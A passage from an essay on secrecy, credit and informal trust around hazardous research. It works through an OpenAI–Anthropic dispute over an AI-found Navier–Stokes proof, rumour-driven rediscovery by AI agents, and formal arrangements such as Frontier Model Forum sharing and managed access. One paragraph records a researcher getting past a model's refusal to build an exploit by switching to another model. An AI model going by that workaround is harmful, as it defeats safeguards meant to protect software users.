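In a statement that Willison quotes in part, Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt "after information about our work had reached OpenAI". According to Scientific American, he also alleges that OpenAI then concentrated on the version of the problem with an outside force, which mathematicians had often ignored. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer.

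OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It added that it thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The company points out that the two sides' proofs differ significantly. It also says it assigned agents to every version of the problem, in which case they would not have needed the pair's work to know which version to try.

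Outsiders cannot settle this from what the two sides have published. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists the missing facts: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain. OpenAI holds most of this evidence, so Buckmaster is in the same position as a chef who suspects that a confidant has shared a secret.

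The two sides also disagree about an offer of credit. OpenAI suggested that Buckmaster become lead author of a rewritten version of its Navier–Stokes proof, but it would not include Alpöge as an author. Buckmaster wrote that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, "twice asserted that he wanted Levent [Alpöge] removed from authorship". Bubeck says he never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work, and only thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. These accounts may describe the same proposal, since OpenAI publicly recognised that Buckmaster and Alpöge had been first to solve the forced Euler problem.

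Bubeck also said the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. He said he had wanted to let them use OpenAI's internal model to try to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but did not know how he could give a competitor's employee access. Buckmaster, who describes the project as a personal collaboration, declined OpenAI's offers and said he would go public. Bubeck then asked why he would ruin his career, which Buckmaster took as a threat. Bubeck has apologised for the remark and says he withdrew it immediately.

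Even if Bubeck's account is accurate, his reasoning is a problem for informal cooperation between AI companies. When two friends at rival companies work together, each employer may see the other person as a representative of its rival. The researcher with the cheaper training method relies on such a friendship, and her friend's managers may not consider it private.

### How mathematicians responded

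On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published a declaration that came out of a week of discussions among them (Tao, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). They argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that producing proofs faster and faster could destroy the conditions that give rise to new ideas. A week later, the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

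OpenAI lost some goodwill because of the declaration. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, had appeared in a promotional video for the company a few months earlier. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reports that he now had conflicted feelings about the video and thought the situation had deteriorated markedly. But the declaration criticises the goals of AI companies in general, not OpenAI's treatment of two colleagues.

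Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, did not sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and accepts much of the declaration, but objects mainly that it ranks understanding above solving problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both people who seek understanding mainly to solve problems and people who do the reverse. He did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong, and he feared that the community might become bitterly divided. Gowers disclosed that he has contacts at OpenAI and free access to some of its models, but said the company has never paid him.

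Others were more favourable. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) celebrates the solution as a milestone, but says that most mathematicians cannot use the model that found it, which it calls a major problem. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well", because ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before.

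These reactions show how hard it is for a community to punish a breach when its members disagree about what the breach was. Some objected to how OpenAI had treated Buckmaster and Alpöge, some to its closed model, and some to companies using famous problems as advertisements. Comedians can act together against a thief partly because their rule on who owns a joke is simple. A chef can also stop answering a colleague's questions, but mathematicians had little to withhold because OpenAI's agents could learn from decades of published mathematics.

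OpenAI still seems to want mathematicians' approval. It said it did not intend to claim the prize. In the same month, nine researchers formed an independent group to advise AI companies, and they have been helping OpenAI coordinate the release of further results. Gowers is a member, and so is Martin Hairer, who signed the declaration. No published account identifies the person who first talked about the pair's unfinished work, so none of this affected that person.

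Because the dispute was about credit and the proof endangered nobody, the case is a poor guide to how people would handle a hazardous result. Mathematicians might show more restraint if lives were at stake. But Buckmaster could complain because he knew what he had lost, and OpenAI had good reason to announce its success. A company that rediscovered a dangerous method would have good reason to say nothing, so there might be no complaint.

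### When a rumour is enough

Secrecy used to protect a method fairly well, because a rival who knew that something was possible still had to work out how to do it. The Navier–Stokes case suggests that AI agents can now do some of this work within days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company tried the problem because of rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a similar one.

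A simple model shows how a rumour can have this effect. Suppose a company believes that a search has probability *p* of success, that success would be worth *V*, and that the search would cost *C*. It will search if

*pV* > *C*

As an illustration, if success is worth $50 million and a search costs $5 million, the search is worthwhile only if the company thinks its chance of success is above 10%. It might put its chance at 4% and do nothing. If it then heard a rumour that a competitor had succeeded, it might raise its estimate to 20% and start searching, even though the rumour contained no part of the method.

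Under the same model, a rumour matters less as searches get cheaper. If better agents reduce the cost of a search to $1 million, the company will search whenever it thinks its chance of success is above 2%, so it would have started without the rumour. This may partly apply to OpenAI, which also wanted to test an AI model whose abilities had just jumped and might have tried the Millennium problems a few weeks later anyway. A rumour therefore matters most for problems that agents can solve but that are still too expensive to attempt when success seems unlikely.

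OpenAI had more to work from than a rumour that a result existed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that both sides relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already shown that a version of the Euler equations breaks down under a less smooth force. OpenAI also had some contact with the other side while its agents were running. Bubeck says Alpöge wrote to an OpenAI employee that Wednesday, the day after the effort began. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI learned during that week which route the other side had taken.

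Computer security offers a second test. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, claimed in August 2026 that a rumour of a software flaw is now enough for someone to find a way to exploit it. His evidence, as reported by Willison (2026) and Schneier (2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*), supports a somewhat weaker claim.

| What the searchers knew | Who searched | What happened |
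|---|---|---|
| A mistaken rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems | OpenAI's agents | They solved Navier–Stokes in about 88 hours |
| Roughly what a software flaw was about | Madhavapeddy's own agents | They found a way to exploit it |
| A repair that the maintainers had posted for discussion | Unknown outsiders | They began probing Madhavapeddy's website within about ten minutes |

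The outsiders were reacting to a visible repair, which reveals much more than a rumour does. Madhavapeddy's own agents found the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". That is closer to his claim, but the agents still had more to go on than the knowledge that some flaw existed. The maker's safeguards did not stop him either, because when Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

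People using AI may find many flaws without even a hint. The maintainer of rclone, a cloud storage file manager, said that his project had received about 20 reports of security problems in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month, roughly 240 times the earlier rate. He said about three-quarters of the recent reports had some substance. If people using AI find this many flaws without a rumour, it is hard to tell how much one adds. The best test would give only some agents a hint and compare how often and how quickly each group succeeds. Neither Madhavapeddy nor OpenAI made that comparison.

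A hint can still matter a lot before a repair is available. OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) records the history of an OCaml flaw that is probably the one Madhavapeddy described. The maintainers received a report on 11 August, posted a repair publicly on 14 August and released it on 20 August. If outsiders started probing ten minutes after the repair appeared, they had almost six days before most users could install it. The usual delay before disclosing a flaw gives little protection if people can work out what it is from the preparations to fix it.

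### Keeping quiet about a result's existence

Proofs and software flaws are unusually easy for agents to rediscover because agents can check their own results. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, and an exploit either works or it doesn't, so agents can try thousands of ideas without human help. A cheaper training method is harder to confirm, because a saving in a small model may disappear in a large one and a full-scale trial is expensive. Leading AI companies can afford such trials, and they are the organisations the researcher most needs to keep her method from.

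The rule against passing on secrets does not clearly cover this danger. Suppose the researcher's friend says at a party that someone has cut the cost of training by a fifth by changing a single step. He has not explained the method and may believe he has kept his promise. But a listener from a rival company now knows how large the saving is and that one change is enough to achieve it, so the company has a good idea of what to tell its agents to look for. To protect the researcher, the rule would have to forbid her friend from mentioning that she had found anything.

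Conjecture's 2022 policy treated even the company's interest in a known technique as something to conceal. Some readers found this excessive, but it is easier to defend now. Hiding that a result exists is still difficult, since people can also learn from silence, as Flerov did from the missing fission papers. If a well-known researcher suddenly stops discussing her project and asks a company for a large amount of computing time, colleagues may guess that she has found something.

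Fear of rediscovery can also make people publish sooner. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results early because word of them had reached OpenAI, and Buckmaster apologised that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop". Releasing early only made their work less polished. Someone who expects a rival to rediscover a hazardous finding within a week may conclude that withholding it is pointless, and release it to get the credit or to warn others.

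Tao also expects the opposite reaction. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, he warns that mathematicians may stop sharing promising research directions, because a rumour can set off a huge effort by AI agents before the original project has had time to develop. Such silence might be welcome when a finding is hazardous. But it would also hide earlier decisions to withhold the finding, so a researcher who rediscovered it would not know that anyone had judged it too dangerous, and would have to decide alone whether to release it.

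## Arrangements between custom and contract

If researchers trusted an organisation to record decisions to withhold hazardous findings, someone who rediscovered one could learn that it had already been withheld. No organisation does this for AI research as a whole, but companies, biologists and academics have set up or proposed several arrangements that add some structure to informal trust, usually by writing down who may know something and who decides whether to tell more people.

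### What the leading companies tell each other

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year defining its scope. It covers three kinds of information:

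- flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards
- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to steal or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack

Each member of the Frontier Model Forum decides what to share, but it may use what it receives only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, safety tests and training data that fixes a known safety gap. Members have therefore promised to limit how they use the information as well as to keep it secret, much as Nate Soares wanted for interpretability research.

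The cheaper training method fits none of the three categories. The agreement mostly covers protective information, which rivals would exchange anyway under von Hippel's model because they lose little by sharing it.

The Forum has not described any penalty for a company that misuses what it learns. Other members could presumably stop sharing with it, but they would first have to notice the misuse, which would happen inside the company's own training runs.

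There is little public information about the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published after a year of operation, reports that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of methods for getting around safeguards, and improved safety protocols. It says this helped them make their models safer, but does not give the number of reports or an example of a flaw that a member fixed as a result. The most specific account is Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which cites unnamed sources who said the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copied their models by collecting the models' answers. That use protects the companies' commercial lead at least as much as it protects the public.

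Outsiders therefore can't tell how well the agreement works. The National Security Agency at least gave approximate figures for the cryptography papers it reviewed. The Forum could likewise publish how many flaws members reported, how many led to repairs and how long the repairs took, without describing the flaws.

### Incident reports and biology tests

The Forum's 2026 brief distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting. In voluntary sharing, companies exchange information continuously and expect to receive some in return. An incident report goes to a government authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because the law requires it. Many near misses don't meet that definition, and the Forum wants companies to discuss these through voluntary channels. It warns that if taking part could trigger a duty to report, companies "will rationally limit what they share".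 This is plausible, though the Forum's members have an interest in the conclusion because they would bear that duty.

The Forum has also suggested what evaluators should reveal when they test whether a model could help someone misuse biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published ten days before the members announced their agreement, recommends three levels of disclosure:

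| Who should receive it | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and known researchers | Detailed descriptions of a threat, full methods and detailed results |
| Only those responsible for the model or for national security | Specific flaws, training data and private test questions |

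These levels are recommendations, and the evaluator decides how to apply them. The Forum mentions no penalty for ignoring them and does not say how many evaluators follow them.

Experts disagreed about how widely to share techniques for drawing more capability out of a model during a test, such as giving it tools or extra training. Evaluators need to know which techniques their colleagues used to compare results, but the same techniques could help someone misuse a model. Many experts wanted them to be public, but the Forum found too little agreement for that and placed them in the middle tier. It thought evaluators might safely publish how many hours they had spent on such techniques. Some experts also wanted more openness whenever a developer claims that its model cannot do something dangerous, since outsiders need evidence to check the claim.

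The right tier can depend on the result. An evaluator might normally name the field of biology it tested, but leave it out if the model did alarmingly well. Regular readers could notice the omission and infer why, as Flerov did when fission papers disappeared. Evaluators could avoid this by deciding what to publish before they see the results, though they would then sometimes withhold harmless information.

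### The limits that competition law sets

If competing companies jointly decided to withhold a method, or to stop dealing with a company that had leaked one, a court might treat this as an illegal restraint on competition. Just Security, an online publication on law and policy, reports that companies can ask the US authorities for advice, but the answer often takes months. It argues that fear of competition law has discouraged AI companies from responding together to the copying of their models. The cooperation that Bloomberg Law reported suggests that this fear has not stopped them entirely.

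In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to give companies more protection. Banks's office presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). According to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* from Schiff's office (2026), companies could share information about the theft, copying or weaponisation of American models by adversaries. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and prove that their conduct qualified for protection. In September, senators also tried to add an exemption from competition law for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

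Boycotts would remain illegal under the July bill, which matters because exclusion is the main sanction in most informal systems. Chefs can each decide on their own to stop answering a thief's questions, but if six AI companies agreed to cut off a seventh for leaking a method, they might be organising a boycott.

Three of the Forum's members want to go further. OpenAI said in September that it was working with the other two, Anthropic and Google, on a body to set standards, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, and a government agency supervises it. But *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group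 Takes Shape* (The Information) reports that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. Such a body could set rules on hazardous findings and punish members who broke them, but unless the law required membership, a company facing a serious penalty could leave.

### A code for withholding research

The Forum's arrangements leave most decisions to companies. Navaie, who found no independent checks in a pilot review of ten alignment papers, proposed a code in July 2026 that would make such decisions easier for outsiders to examine. Researchers would normally publish their evidence, but could limit disclosure in stages:

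- **Level 0:** they publish everything the law allows.
- **Level 1:** they publish the work but remove dangerous details, such as attack instructions or a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.
- **Level 2:** they give sensitive material to vetted outsiders under agreed terms.
- **Level 3:** they announce that they are withholding something and why, and release it once the risk has fallen or defences exist.

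Any restriction would then go through a review:

1. A committee meets, made up of at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the subject. A company may use its own safety team in place of the outside expert if the knowledge is proprietary. It still needs a named external reviewer if the research claims to reduce the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures.
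2. The committee records who could misuse the material, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether removing details would help, which level applies and when to reconsider. If it leaves out any of these, it should not approve the restriction.
3. The members sign an entry in a public log, which gives the level, the type of material withheld and the date for reconsidering.
4. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the committee's independence or a delay past that date. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half its members must not have taken part in the original decision.

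Navaie's code answers several complaints about secrecy in AI safety. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) objected that Conjecture's policy left decisions to one coordinator, did not clearly explain which technologies belonged at which level, and set no consequences for the coordinator's mistakes. Under Navaie's code, several named people would have to give reasons, and a company could not cite a hazard merely to avoid embarrassment.

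The code would do much less to stop a dangerous release. The committee meets only when somebody wants to withhold something, so a researcher who posts a hazardous method online never has to go before the committee. More people also learn the secret with each review, and still more learn it if there is an appeal.

The public log may also reveal too much. Navaie argues that researchers can reveal that a restriction exists without defeating it, but the Navier–Stokes case makes this doubtful. If the log showed that a well-known team had withheld code for training language models, a competitor would have a strong hint about where to look. The committee could file the entry privately and publish it later, but outsiders could not challenge the decision until then.

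### What Navaie has tested

Navaie also scored eight influential alignment papers against the code, to see whether its standards were clear enough to apply. A second person independently scored three of the papers on eight principles each. They agreed in 83% of these 24 cases. Their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that two people can use the scoring system similarly, but 24 scores leave a lot of uncertainty. Navaie also chose the papers by hand and describes the exercise as an in-house check.

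Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the table shows averages between 0.75 and 1 for three of the four groups. The scale runs from 0 to 2, and a 1 means strong internal checks without an independent one. The papers may still have lacked outside checks, but they scored higher than the text suggests.

More importantly, both the pilot and this exercise examined how researchers document their work. No committee reviewed a dangerous finding and nobody measured whether a secret leaked, so the results provide no evidence that the code would keep such a finding secret. Navaie calls the code a proposal and recommends a controlled trial with a journal, funder or laboratory.

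Ignoring the code currently carries no penalty. Navaie expects that a company adopting it alone would bear an expense its competitors did not, and therefore wants conferences, funders and regulators to require it. Conferences could reject papers that did not comply, and random audits would make it risky to claim compliance falsely. These penalties would matter to academics but would have little effect on a company that had stopped publishing its training methods.

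### Giving sensitive data only to vetted people

Biologists have already used something like Navaie's second level, called managed access, in which an organisation gives hazardous material only to people it has vetted, on stated conditions. Nobody had such a system ready when a US advisory board wanted to restrict the H5N1 papers. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists arranged one for a study of toxins.

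Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous genes with software that mostly looks for sequences resembling known threats. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins. They produced more than 70,000 versions that had different sequences but might still work, and tested them on four screening programs, which missed many. The researchers told the developers privately, and after repairs the programs caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to be harmful. Nobody made the proteins, so the number that would have been toxic is unknown.

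The team published the study in *Science* but left out the most sensitive data and code. They gave these to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Researchers who want them must say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and biosecurity experts review each request. Successful applicants sign terms of use that include confidentiality. The arrangement sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, and allows for later release and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

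This arrangement has several advantages over a promise between friends. The recipients know exactly what they have agreed to, and an organisation with no stake in the research decides who else may see the data. Someone who breaks the terms could lose access and face legal action. The arrangement also lets other scientists check the results, which reduces the drawbacks of secrecy. But it is recent, and a leak of copied data would be hard to trace, so the lack of a known breach is only weak evidence that recipients follow the terms.

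The case was also unusually well suited to managed access. The authors could publish their main finding, that redesigned toxins could evade the software, because the developers had repaired much of the weakness, and they could restrict access to the particular sequences. Even so, a skilled person could use the same public tools to design new ones. The researcher's training method can't be split into a publishable finding and restricted details, because the idea alone may be all a rival needs. Restricting access to her code and detailed results might delay a rival by some weeks.

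### Review boards inside companies

A company can also set up a committee of its own staff to decide what research to share outside the company. Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2023 that each leading AI company create a board with at least one member from its technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would skim most papers and examine only the worrying ones. Wasil and colleagues estimated that only three to ten major decisions a year at each company would need a full review, so they expected the work to be manageable.

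Wasil and colleagues wanted researchers to consult the board before a large training run or a first draft, because restricting a finding becomes harder once people have put work into it. They also proposed a questionnaire that asks researchers, among other things, to suppose that a release had caused a catastrophe and explain how it might have happened. In medicine, checklists have reduced deaths and improved communication, but they seem to work best where managers already take safety seriously. Without that commitment, researchers who have decided to publish may give whatever answers justify their decision.

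The proposal left each company to decide whether its board could block a release or only advise. An advisory board may be easy to ignore. The proposal also warned that a member who opposed a paper executives were excited about might fear retaliation. Outside members, such as those Navaie proposes, would have less to fear, though a company would be reluctant to show them its most valuable methods.

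Boards of this general kind already exist. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks in 2022 to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. DeepMind's later embargo on strategic papers shows that companies can also use review for commercial ends. A board has power only over its own organization's employees, who could lose their jobs for publishing without permission.

The same authors recommended time-stamped archives, which would give researchers some reward for keeping quiet. When another team announced a similar result, the first team would publish its stored paper with a note explaining the delay. The reward would be incomplete because the two teams would probably share the citations, and somebody would have to judge whether the results were similar enough.

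### Whether rules weaken good faith

All these arrangements could weaken the trust they are supposed to support, because people who keep a confidence out of loyalty may start to treat a written rule as the whole of their duty. The best-known evidence comes from ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that late collections roughly doubled at those six centres and stayed high after they abolished the fine. Parents seem to have stopped feeling guilty about keeping a teacher waiting and started to see the extra time as something they could buy. A researcher who signs a list of forbidden disclosures might similarly feel free to discuss anything the list leaves out.

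Formal rules can also lead people to share information off the record. If a researcher has to log every disclosure, she may prefer to describe her method over dinner. The Forum makes the same point about companies in its warning about incident reports, since their lawyers may advise them not to write down anything a regulator could later demand. The community would then know less than before about who had told whom, even with an official record.

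Other evidence suggests that rules and norms often support each other. Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, surveyed managers whose companies had outsourced computer services. Those with more detailed contracts also reported closer cooperation with their suppliers. The survey does not prove that contracts create trust, since partners who already trust each other may find it easier to write detailed contracts, but it is evidence against the idea that contracts usually destroy trust. The life scientists whom Pham-Kanter and colleagues surveyed said that both funders' policies and their advisors' example encouraged them to share. In the influenza network, the scientist in Madagascar received credit through a written promise after custom had failed to secure it.

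The Haifa fine was also small and known to everyone, and paying it ended the matter. A researcher who loses access to confidential data, or her colleagues' trust, can't restore it with a small payment. Rules therefore seem most likely to displace good faith when they set a small penalty for a breach or punish people for being candid. They are more likely to strengthen it when they settle questions that members cannot settle alone, such as who may give permission to share. Conjecture avoided punishing candour by treating employees' mistakes leniently.

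Nobody has tested the effect on AI researchers. The fear that they will share work underground is especially hard to test because such conversations leave no record.

### How the arrangements compare with custom

The table sets the arrangements beside plain custom on the four tests of whether a norm governs.

| Arrangement | Do people know the rule? | Would others notice a breach? | What would a violator lose? | Whom does it cover? |
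|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain custom | Partly, but they disagree about which findings it covers | Rarely, if only an idea leaks | Trust, invitations and perhaps jobs | People who value the community's opinion |
| Forum's sharing agreement | Yes, in writing | Rarely, because misuse happens inside a company | Probably access to further information | Six companies |
| Forum's biology tiers | Yes, in general terms | Only if someone publishes too much | Perhaps some reputation | Evaluators who choose to follow them |
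| Navaie's code | Yes, if they adopt it | Often for unexplained withholding, rarely for leaks | Publication or funding, if conferences and funders require it | Researchers who want to withhold something |
| Managed access | Yes, in signed terms | Rarely, once someone has copied the data | Access, and possibly damages in court | People who receive the data, but not those who recreate it |
| Company review board | Yes, if the company explains it | Yes for papers, rarely for conversations | Possibly a job | One company's staff |

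The researcher at the small non-profit could use almost none of these arrangements today. Her employer is not a member of the Forum and may have no review board, and no organisation holds AI training methods the way IBBIS holds protein data. But she could borrow parts of them. Before describing her method, she could ask her friend to agree in writing on what he may use it for, who decides whether to tell anyone else, and when they will reconsider. This would take an hour and prevent most misunderstandings between them. He may not have the authority to promise that his company won't use what he learns, however, and if he asks his manager for permission, he will have to explain why.
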